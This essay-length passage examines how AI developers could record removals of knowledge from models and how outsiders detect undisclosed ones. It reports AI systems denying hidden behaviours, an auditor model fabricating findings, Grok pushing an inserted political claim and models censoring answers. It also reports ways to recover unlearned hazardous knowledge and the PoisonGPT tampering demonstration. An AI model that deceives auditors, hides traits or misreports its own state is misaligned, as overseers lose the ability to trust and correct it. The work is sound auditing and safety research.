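If a public list of removals named a technique for making a virus spread more easily, readers would learn that experts thought the technique worth hiding. That could show someone with bad intentions but little training where to start. Publishing the exact terms that trigger a filter would also help people reword text to get past it.

A company can disclose that it has found dangerous knowledge while withholding the details. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods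 or exact timelines. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards could be filters, further training or something else, and the statement does not mention removing knowledge from any model.

The statement nonetheless includes much of what a cautious log entry would. It gives the general subject, the reason for secrecy and the outside body consulted. It also advises readers to move to the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. It does not name an affected algorithm, set a date for releasing more information or offer a way to object.

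Those gaps caused harm. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that three federal bodies announced on December 2 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The companies did not say in their statement whether the flaws affect the type of mathematics Bitcoin depends on. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had "rattled markets". Better coordination between officials would have avoided some of this. Naming the affected algorithms would also have helped, but it would have shown attackers where to look.

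Outsiders also cannot check the December findings. The public has neither code nor proof, so it has to trust the companies and the government. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so there was little danger in publishing. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys. The AES result was harder to check, because even a machine-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

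The argument that disclosure is dangerous justifies withholding specifics that would help an attacker, but not hiding the category of knowledge removed. Developers already name the categories they restrict, as Anthropic does for Fable. Telling a biology teacher that a model lacks some virology knowledge would help an attacker very little.

### Trade secrets and the cost of keeping records

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A developer could argue that its filters, thresholds and mix of training data qualify. A rival who read a full log of removals might learn which data the developer considered worth cleaning and copy those choices without running the experiments behind them.

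This is a fair reason to leave the technical settings out of a public entry, and a reader who wants to know why a model is poor at virology doesn't need the filter's threshold. But researchers at AI companies already publish a good deal about their methods. Chen and colleagues reported how accurate their weapons filter was, and Roland and colleagues described how to build and delete a module.

Commercial secrecy is hardest to accept when it covers who asked for a removal. A drug manufacturer that wanted a model to forget a side effect would call its request confidential business, but patients and doctors would need to know about it to judge the removal. A developer could ordinarily keep customers' names confidential but make an exception for anyone who requests or pays for the removal of public information.

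Cost is a weaker objection. The software that handles erasure requests could write most of each log entry, and the public would need only one line for the whole class, so a developer with a million requests would not need a clerk to spend ten minutes on each, which would take about 90 years of full-time work. Testing, unlike logging, is expensive. That may justify auditing a sample of removals and placing lighter duties on small developers, but it does not justify a large developer having no entry for a decision its own staff approved.

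### How archives describe what they will not show

Archives hold many records that the public may not read, but they usually disclose that these records exist. When archivists at a US presidential library remove a restricted document from an open file, they put a withdrawal sheet in the file. The sheet typically lists the document's type, subject or title, and date, with a code for the legal ground of the restriction. Researchers can ask for a review of the document. The online catalogue of Britain's National Archives lists many closed files with the date on which they are due to open. If a file's title would reveal the secret, the archives can withhold the title too.

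Courts have developed a similar practice for freedom of information disputes. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), US judges have been able to require an agency to index the documents it is withholding and give a reason for each. A judge who doubts the reasons can read the documents in private. In rare cases an agency may refuse even to confirm that a record exists. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a Soviet submarine.

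A developer could combine these practices by splitting each entry in two. For requests like Marsh's, the public half might read: "July to September 2026. Class P-1, facts about private individuals removed at their request: 100 to 249 removals. Method: training-data and output filters. Approved by the privacy office. Next review January 2027." The sealed half would hold the names, the requests and the test results. If a journalist asked whether Marsh was among them, the developer would neither confirm nor deny it. It would have to give the same answer about people who had never made a request. Otherwise its refusal to answer would reveal that Marsh had made one, just as an odd refusal by a model can. The developer would need to take similar care with notices to the publishers of affected articles.

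The public half reports a range because exact figures can reveal information about individual requests. If the count rose from 41 to 42 the day after a local scandal, readers could guess whose request it was. US law similarly requires companies that report national security orders to use ranges, to avoid revealing too much about investigations.

Publishing only a count of removals works well for private individuals but badly for subjects of public interest. Readers who see "100 to 249 removals" cannot tell whether a drug's side effects are among them, so they cannot object to that loss. People were able to object to the detention-records schedule because the notice described each class of records. An entry by category must therefore be narrow enough for the people affected to recognise themselves. "Health information" would be too broad, but "reported side effects of prescription drugs" would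 be narrow enough and would not name any patient.

### Delays and sealed entries

Some secrets become less dangerous with time. Under a 2009 executive order, most classified US records of historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A delay in disclosing what was removed from a model has to be closer to 90 days than to 25 years, because the developer may retire the model within a year or two. An entry published after that could still be useful to historians, but it would be too late to help users get better answers from the model.

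The cryptography findings show why a fixed delay is hard to set. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so publication would harm them less after that. Other organisations may take longer. Someone who has stored encrypted messages could also use a published attack to read them years later. A developer could publish a review date instead of a release date, and say at each review whether the original reason still holds.

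For details that have to stay secret, the remaining option is to let a regulator read the sealed half. Regulators in other industries routinely handle confidential files, so this answers most of the privacy argument and much of the trade-secret argument. It works less well when the government itself wants the secrecy. The US government helped decide what the public would learn about the cryptographic weaknesses, so its officials would be poor judges of whether the companies had withheld too much.

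The US National Archives has itself failed in this way. In 2006 the historian Matthew Aid revealed that documents he had copied there years earlier had disappeared from the open shelves. Government agencies had been withdrawing them as classified, and the archives had signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force that helped conceal the withdrawals. An audit by the archives' own oversight office counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records. In about a quarter of those it sampled, the agencies clearly had no proper grounds for the withdrawal. Aid could show that documents were missing because he had kept copies. Users of a model rarely have copies, so a developer that seals an entry should at least publish its number, its date and the name of a reviewer who had no part in requesting the removal.

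## Is the removed knowledge gone or only hidden?

Most unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights and only make it harder to reach. Hiding it may be enough for some purposes, but a removal record would be false if it listed hidden knowledge as "destroyed".

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes fundamental mismatches between unlearning methods and what people want from them in law and policy. For example, a novelist may not want a chatbot to reproduce her book. If the developer removes the book's text from the weights, the model may still write a close imitation based on reviews and plot summaries. If the developer instead blocks passages from the book at the output, she gets roughly what she wanted, but the book is still in the weights. In either case, the developer could say the model had "unlearned" her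 novel.

### Teaching a model some of the facts again

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish removal from hiding. They simulated an attacker who has some of the facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed. They trained the model on those facts, then asked it about other removed facts that can't be inferred from them. If the weights no longer contained the knowledge, this training should not have helped the model answer.

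It restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so a model that once answered 75% of the questions correctly would be back at about 66%. The models had learned this knowledge in their original training, and it is the kind a government or company would most likely want to remove.

A blog post, *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, gives a plausible reason why further training quickly restores unlearned abilities. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so the structure that supports an ability stays in place. Further training only has to reconnect that structure to the answers, which is much quicker than learning the subject from scratch. Rathi and Radford cite seven papers to support their claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes other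 attacks by Łucki and colleagues on models unlearned with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, and that both mostly obscure knowledge.

Feng, Xu and colleagues dispute this kind of evidence in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They argue that some tests put a lot of new information into the model, and so reteach the knowledge they supposedly recover. They also found that results vary greatly from task to task. Their criticism is serious for any test that trains a model on the same facts used to test it later. It applies much less to Deeb and Roger's result, because their attacker never had the facts being tested. However, Deeb and Roger's test is two years old and covers only the methods of its time.

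In a summary on the website of MATS, the research programme Deeb belonged to, Deeb and Roger also warn that a test may overestimate how well unlearning holds up if the model learned the target facts in an extra round of fine-tuning. Experiments on TOFU always add the facts about its invented authors this way. A method that fails on TOFU could therefore do even worse on what a model learned in its original training.

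### Asking in a different way

Most users can't retrain a commercial model and can only ask it questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how much questions alone can recover. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on TOFU's 200 authors, then tried four methods of making it forget two of them. Three of the methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999 out of 1 on the benchmark's usual test, so the unlearned model behaved much like one that had never seen the two authors. The fourth, RMU, scored 0.765.

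The researchers then had a second model rewrite the 40 questions about those authors in eight manipulative styles and revise the versions that failed. A third model judged how much of the right answer each reply revealed. On average, the attacks succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of trials, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% against the model that had not undergone unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post on the study, describes a gap between appearing to forget information and resisting attempts to recover it.

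These rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. The judge counted any reply that scored above 0.2 out of 1 as a leak, and one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. In one, the model answered that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. Some of the facts are also easy to guess. The paper's leading example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could infer from the surname.

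As with the soft-token probe, there was no comparison with a model that had never learned the facts, so some of the apparent recovery may be guesswork. Guesswork is unlikely to explain all of it, since one unlearned model correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

Questions asked without manipulation recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) passed the threshold for a leak. The threshold depended on how many words a reply shared with a reference answer, so it may have missed correct answers in other scripts. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all had zero.

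Knowledge can also affect an answer when nobody asks for it directly. A model that denies knowing that the accountant Marsh went bankrupt might still tell a lender that he is a bad risk. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, using questions that take several steps of reasoning. They found existing methods vulnerable both to these questions and to light retraining.

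*ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether a model still has knowledge connected to a person or thing after it stops answering questions that use the name. It uses questions that the models answered perfectly before unlearning. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, still got 58% to 69% of them right after unlearning by three methods. A Llama 3 model got only 35% to 40% right, but most of that drop was general damage, since its accuracy also fell to between 37% and 52% on a control set that unlearning should have left alone. Qwen had some general damage too, with its control score falling to about 75%.

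### Traces inside the model

Auditors with access to a model's internal signals can look for traces of the forgotten data without relying on the model's answers. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers on those signals to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set, then estimated how much of this information survived unlearning.

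Write $Y$ for whether a text was in the forget set, $B$ for the original model's internal signals when it processes the text, and $U$ for the unlearned model's signals. The information that each model carries about $Y$ splits into a part that only that model has and a part that both share, $I_\cap$:

$$I(Y;B)=I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}+I_{\cap},\qquad I(Y;U)=I^{U}_{\text{uniq}}+I_{\cap}$$

The term $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$ measures what unlearning removed, and $I_\cap$ measures what it left behind, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge. Because $Y$ is a yes-or-no label, residual knowledge can be at most one bit. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002. Across three families of models, residual knowledge correlated with the success of two known attacks at 0.45 to 0.71, and it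 predicted their success better than a standard membership test did.

By the first equation, the removed and residual parts should add up to the same total for every method, because they all start from the same model. In the Llama results they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so the estimates must be rough. The gap between retraining and the other methods is probably too large for these errors to explain, but the ranking of the other methods is less certain.

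The measure also detects only whether a text was in the forget set, not its content. This may explain why RMU left the least residual knowledge here but leaked the most in Gupta and colleagues' attacks. RMU redirects the model's internal signals for the forgotten texts, so a test based on those signals may overstate how well it works. A developer could present RMU as either the best or the worst method by reporting only one of the two results.

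In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether public models still held the cybersecurity knowledge that other researchers had trained them to forget. On the usual test, in which a model chooses A, B, C or D, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

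In another experiment, the researchers took several models and returned a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons, the small units that make up its layers, to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers went back to first place. So few neurons could hardly have held the missing knowledge, so it must have remained elsewhere in the model. A model might recognise some right answers from their wording alone, but this result is harder to explain that way.

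The study found two ways in which unlearning hides an answer. In some models, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the rest of the calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test work this way. In others, including models unlearned with gradient ascent, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Nine of the 23 models did not keep the right answer in first place on most questions, so the finding doesn't cover every case.

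Deleting a fact more thoroughly is possible but takes more work. In a companion study, Anthropic's researchers tried to delete 18 facts and succeeded with 15, each of which required altering between 44 and 273 neurons. After they deleted a model's knowledge of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A user couldn't tell from that answer that the model had ever stored the right one.

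Triggers can also damage answers that nobody meant to change. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes research in which a model gave worse answers to harmless questions when they contained words from the forget set. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies in up to 98.7% of test cases that the original model could answer. That figure is the worst result from a deliberate search for such failures, so it doesn't measure how often everyday questions fail. Still, a record listing "cybersecurity knowledge removed" could be wrong in two ways, because the knowledge might remain in the weights and the model might no longer give sensible answers to ordinary questions that mention a password.

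### How well filtering lasts

Models that never see the material during training are much better at resisting later attempts to teach it to them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from models' pretraining data. The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Deleting a purpose-built module is nearly as effective, as Roland and colleagues found with GRAM, but it only works if the developer planned for it before training.

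Removal can make knowledge harder to restore but not impossible, because someone with enough biology text and computing power can teach any model biology. If the knowledge is gone and not just hidden, an attacker has to supply it instead of recovering it from the model.

Filtering the training data does not necessarily remove the knowledge either. The model that Chen and colleagues trained without weapons material still scored above chance on hazardous questions. Filtering has also fallen short in models that learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses models such as Evo 2, which anyone can download and modify. Developers leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data, but Scale AI, a partner in the research, says that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers and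 that common techniques can recover it. Related organisms share much of their biology, so a model could plausibly infer some of the filtered information from the data that remains.

The claim that a model was "never trained on" certain material is about the training data, and its accuracy depends on how well the filter removed that material. A developer can make the claim honestly and check it against the training set, but it doesn't establish what the model can work out.

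### When hiding is enough

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about its filtering study, is sceptical of suppression but says it might plausibly work in one setting, where people can reach the model only through interfaces that the developer monitors. Most people who use a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, and the developer can watch for users who keep trying to get round a block. Once the developer publishes the weights, people can retrain the model and the developer can no longer monitor how they use it.

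Marsh may only need the model to stop mentioning his bankruptcy to a curious neighbour, even if a determined expert could still extract it. But hiding is a poor substitute for filtering when the knowledge is a method of making a virus more dangerous, because the threat comes from determined experts.

Developers may also be able to go from hiding an ability to something closer to removing it. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* recommends distillation, training another model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. Because those outputs no longer show the ability, the new model is unlikely to learn the computations behind it. Distillation takes far more compute than changing a few weights, though.

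Hiding knowledge instead of erasing it helps people who object to a removal, because the developer can restore it. If a company removed knowledge of a drug's side effects from a model and a reviewer later found the removal unjustified, the company could probably restore suppressed knowledge quickly and inexpensively, even without the old checkpoint. A developer that takes objections seriously could reasonably prefer the mildest method that works and save more durable ones for knowledge that is dangerous no matter who has it, but it would have to admit in the record that the method was mild.

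### Words for the record

No single word covers all these cases. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for comparing unlearning research. The framework connects each removal request to the system's boundaries, the target's location, the type of intervention and the claims that the evidence supports. A removal record could do something similar more simply, by using a term that describes what the developer did and letting the test results show the effect. Four terms would cover most removals.

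| Term in the record | What the developer did | What might still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on | Filtered the material out before training the model | The filter missed some of it, or the model worked it out from related material |
| Retrained without | Trained the model again without the forget set | As above; an older checkpoint may also still have the knowledge |
| Weights altered | Changed a trained model by unlearning, editing or deleting a module | Further training, indirect questions or compression could bring the knowledge back |
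| Output blocked | Put a filter or hidden instructions around unchanged weights | The model still has all of the knowledge |

The third term covers methods ranging from gradient ascent to deleting a module that the developer built for the purpose, so an entry should also name the method. If an entry uses "retrained without", it should specify how much of the training the developer repeated. If the developer repeats only the last round of fine-tuning, the model keeps anything it learned about the subject earlier.

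Some techniques presented as unlearning belong under "output blocked". Gupta and colleagues tested two that leave the model's weights unchanged and add instructions or examples to the user's prompt. When the model had to forget 20 authors, both techniques scored below 0.01 out of 1 on the benchmark's test of forgetting. Yet on the measure its developers had used, one of them still seemed to work about as well with 20 authors as with two.

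An entry also has to specify which version of the model it describes. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding its weights, so that it needs less memory. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, another blog post, cites research from 2024 in which rounding the weights to 4 bits, or sixteen possible values, brought back a substantial fraction of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In a simplified example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.3 and erases the change. A developer could therefore test the full model, record in good faith that the knowledge was gone, and then release a compressed version that still contains it.

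Later updates and other parts of the product raise the same problem. After information about Marsh is removed from a chatbot's model, the chatbot can still retrieve it through a web search or from notes saved in an earlier conversation. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone can't establish that information is gone from such outside stores or will stay gone after later updates. The entry should therefore state whether the removal covers search and memory, and the developer should repeat the tests for each new version.

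The word "destroyed" would still be appropriate in these records when it refers to files. A developer can completely destroy a training dataset or an old checkpoint, and if it was the only copy, nobody can recover it.

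## Can outsiders detect a removal that nobody disclosed?

Every entry discussed so far exists only if a developer writes it. If outsiders could reliably find removals, a missing entry would matter less, and a developer who wrote a false one would risk getting caught. How much outsiders can find depends on their access. Most people can only ask a model questions, but some can inspect its weights or compare two versions of it.

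### Four reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug, and it doesn't mention a side effect. The model may never have learned about the side effect, or the developer may have removed the knowledge. The model may have learned to avoid the question, or a filter outside the model may have blocked the answer. The patient would see much the same thing in all four cases.

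*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) had this problem when it measured how often models refused questions about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when the questions were in Russian. But some of the responses counted as refusals were claims not to know the person. Even these claims are ambiguous, because a model that admits ignorance about some politicians but invents facts about others may have learned to be more careful with the first group.

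The wording of a refusal can hint at its source. GigaChat and YandexGPT often replied with canned text, which suggests a fixed rule or a filter. Refusals that vary from one answer to the next more likely come from the model itself.

### Measuring political suppression in Chinese models

Auditors of Chinese models have an advantage because they know in advance which subjects are sensitive. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025, the auditors asked it to comment on 646 sensitive topics in China and on 20 harmless topics with no country named. Sometimes DeepSeek's programming interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which points to a filter around the model. When the model did answer, the auditors compared its reasoning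 with the final answer. The answer often omitted or reworded sensitive content that appeared in the reasoning, so ignorance cannot explain those omissions. The harmless questions are a weak control, though, because they differ from the sensitive ones in subject as well as in country.

Counting refusals is difficult because models can censor an answer without openly refusing. *R1dacted* (2025), another study of the same model, used a language model to write 30 questions that an ordinary user might ask about each topic, and a classifier to label each answer as censored or not. This method works well for open refusals, but *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that leading Chinese models also change the subject, leave information out or give the official account instead. In an example from *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a model was asked how to propose constitutional amendments for direct elections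 in China. It praised the existing system and said that proposals must go to the National People's Congress, but did not explain how to make one. A program searching for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would count this as an answer. Another reply had an empty reasoning section followed by a refusal, which left an auditor nothing to compare.

Auditors can also test whether a model understands a distinction that its refusals seem to miss. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused to help people organise collective action much more often than they refused to express a political position, even when the action was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. The researchers then asked the models to classify the requests instead of responding to them. Three models did so without refusing and correctly identified 95.2% of the political criticism that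 had little potential for collective action, so they could make a distinction that their refusals did not consistently follow.

People who can alter a model's internal signals can also test whether it still has knowledge it refuses to share. *Refusal Steering* describes a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system. After the researchers added a steering vector, it gave a balanced answer, which showed that the knowledge had not been erased from its weights.

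All these studies began with a list of what might have been removed. Nobody has such a list for removals requested by, say, a drug manufacturer.

### Models that deny what was done to them

A developer could easily train a model to deny having been changed, which would defeat an auditor who simply asks it. AuditBench, a test that *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes, demonstrates this with 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 model. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and then to deny having it. Among the models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, the more effective kind of denial training cut the rate of confession from 51% to 2%.

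*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that current automated auditing systems largely fail against models hardened in this way. Rosu and Wang trained a small model to audit others, and it eventually matched a much larger one. In early attempts, however, it learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They had to train it partly on models with nothing hidden in them to keep false alarms low. An automated auditor therefore needs the same kind of control as the soft-token probe.

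### The names ChatGPT would not write

Users can sometimes learn a lot about an undisclosed removal just by questioning the model. In late 2024, they noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the chatbot replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Users soon found five more names it would not write: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

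Simple experiments narrowed down the cause. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt triggered the error, even in the middle of a conversation. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* reported that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer", so something was matching the exact spelling. The most informative comparison was between OpenAI's consumer apps, which had the fault, and its developer API, which worked normally (Willison, 2024). The block therefore lay outside the model's weights. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database attributes it to a hard-coded filter that stopped the output before it reached the user.

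The reason was harder to establish. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been in prison for bribery, and Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT defamed him. OpenAI attributed the "David Mayer" error to a glitch in a tool that flags names, but would not confirm or deny that a privacy request was behind it. A forum comment on *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* argued that this answer amounted to confirmation. That is a reasonable guess, but fear of lawsuits would explain the errors with Hood's and Turley's names equally well. MSPoweruser retested "David Mayer" for *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* and found that the name worked again.

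Users located the block within days but could not find out who had approved it or why. They were also lucky that it worked the way it did, because a filter that replaced each answer with a vague but fluent one would have attracted much less attention.

### The change to Grok's instructions

The same was true of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast got such a reply after asking for a player's statistics.

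Two days later xAI published an explanation. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives with each question. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track changes, and invited the public to comment on every change.

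xAI did not disclose the exact change or who made it. Grok itself told users that its instructions were to accept the genocide claim as real and mention it "even if the query is unrelated". But as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out, chatbots often invent things, so Grok's account of its own instructions is poor evidence. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covered those remarks, xAI had not clarified whether the same change had caused them.

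Users noticed within hours because the change added something absurd to answers about baseball. An instruction to leave something out would have been harder to spot. Grok had received such an instruction in February, when it briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change too.

Publishing the prompts makes this kind of omission much easier to find, since anyone can compare each version with the one before. The published prompts are probably the closest thing to a public disposal log in any of these cases. But they cover only the instructions, not the weights, and they help only if the published prompt is the one Grok receives. Someone who could bypass internal review and change the live prompt might also leave the public copy unchanged.

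### PoisonGPT

People who download a model can inspect its weights, but they still have to know that something is wrong. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company took GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and used ROME, the method for editing a single fact, to make it answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The model's other answers stayed much the same, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test involving toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

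They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". A programmer who didn't notice the misspelling could have built a product on the model. Mithril disclosed the trick, and Hugging Face disabled the page. The demonstration was sound, though Mithril had a commercial interest in alarming people because it was developing a tool to prove which code and data had produced a model.

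Anyone who suspected the copy could have compared it with EleutherAI's original and found that one matrix differed. That would have exposed the tampering but not which fact had been changed, since a matrix is only a grid of numbers. If EleutherAI had made the edit before its first release, outsiders would have had no unedited version to compare.

### Finding an edit from the weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover an edited fact without the original matrix or any hint about the subject. They tested this on four models, including GPT-J, mainly using edits made with ROME or a closely related method.

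Their tracing method, EditScope, uses the edited matrix in place of a question to recover the answer that the edit inserted. The researchers put the matrix into the model, feed in the same five meaningless tokens each time, and train other weights near the edit until the model outputs that answer. They train on 600 matrices whose edits they know, then test the model on a matrix it has not seen. If that edit moved the Space Needle to Paris, the correct output would be "Paris".

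The method named the inserted answer 97.6% of the time for ROME edits to GPT-J and 91.2% for Qwen2.5, the hardest of the four models. For kinds of fact absent from the practice set, the figures were 94.4% and 87.5%. The researchers think the method works because edits give the new answer far too high a probability. An editing method that avoided this might be harder to trace.

To use EditScope, an investigator must know roughly which editing method to look for and make hundreds of practice edits with that method. Youssef and colleagues made their practice edits on the original model. An investigator without the original would have to use the suspect copy, which might work less well. EditScope also returns only "Paris", so the investigator must still find out what the model now wrongly places there.

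Reversing an edit is simpler. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each a single column multiplied by a single row, which can be ranked by size:

$$W'=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^T,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Here $W'$ is the edited matrix, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the columns and rows, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of each piece. A ROME edit adds one large piece. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix was almost identical to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The researchers therefore deleted the $k$ largest pieces. In newer models the edit is spread over several pieces, so they had to delete more.

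| Model | Original answer restored, at best | Inserted answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63% | 26% |

In one test, an edit had changed a model's answer for the location of the Greek army's headquarters from Athens to Glasgow, and deleting eleven pieces restored the original answer. But a Qwen model edited to name Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series still gave that answer after the treatment. Results seem worse for newer models than for older ones, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

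The same operation can suggest whether anyone edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues deleted up to 15 pieces, one at a time, and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.36 against 1.84. A difference between averages is not enough to determine whether a particular model was edited.

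### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning changes far more weights than a ROME edit, and it can leave detectable traces in a model's answers. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, collected answers from models before and after unlearning and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was over 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the removed material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

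The classifier can use either a model's text or the internal signals just before it chooses each word. Chen, Pal and colleagues found that removal was easier to detect from the internal signals, sometimes much easier. According to Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper, the classifier could detect the unlearning method RMU from the text of answers to unrelated questions 96% of the time in a model with 34 billion weights, but only 54% of the time in one with 7 billion. Guessing would give 50%. NPO, a method that does more general damage, was detectable in the smaller model's text almost every time.

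These figures come from a favourable setting. The researchers knew which models had undergone unlearning, and they trained the classifier on labelled answers from both kinds. They also needed to include questions about the removed subject in the training data. Without them, accuracy on unrelated questions fell to between 51% and 55%, according to the summary. A classifier trained on one model often worked on another, but Papernotes reports that one trained on Llama 3.1 did poorly on other models. Someone investigating a commercial chatbot would usually have no version from before any removal, and would not know what subject had been removed or how.

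False alarms would also be a problem, as they are for an auditor searching for rare removed records. Suppose one in 20 model updates included undisclosed unlearning, and a classifier was right for 90% of the updates that included it and 90% of those that didn't. About two-thirds of its flags would be false. That is good enough for choosing which developers to question, but not for accusing one publicly.

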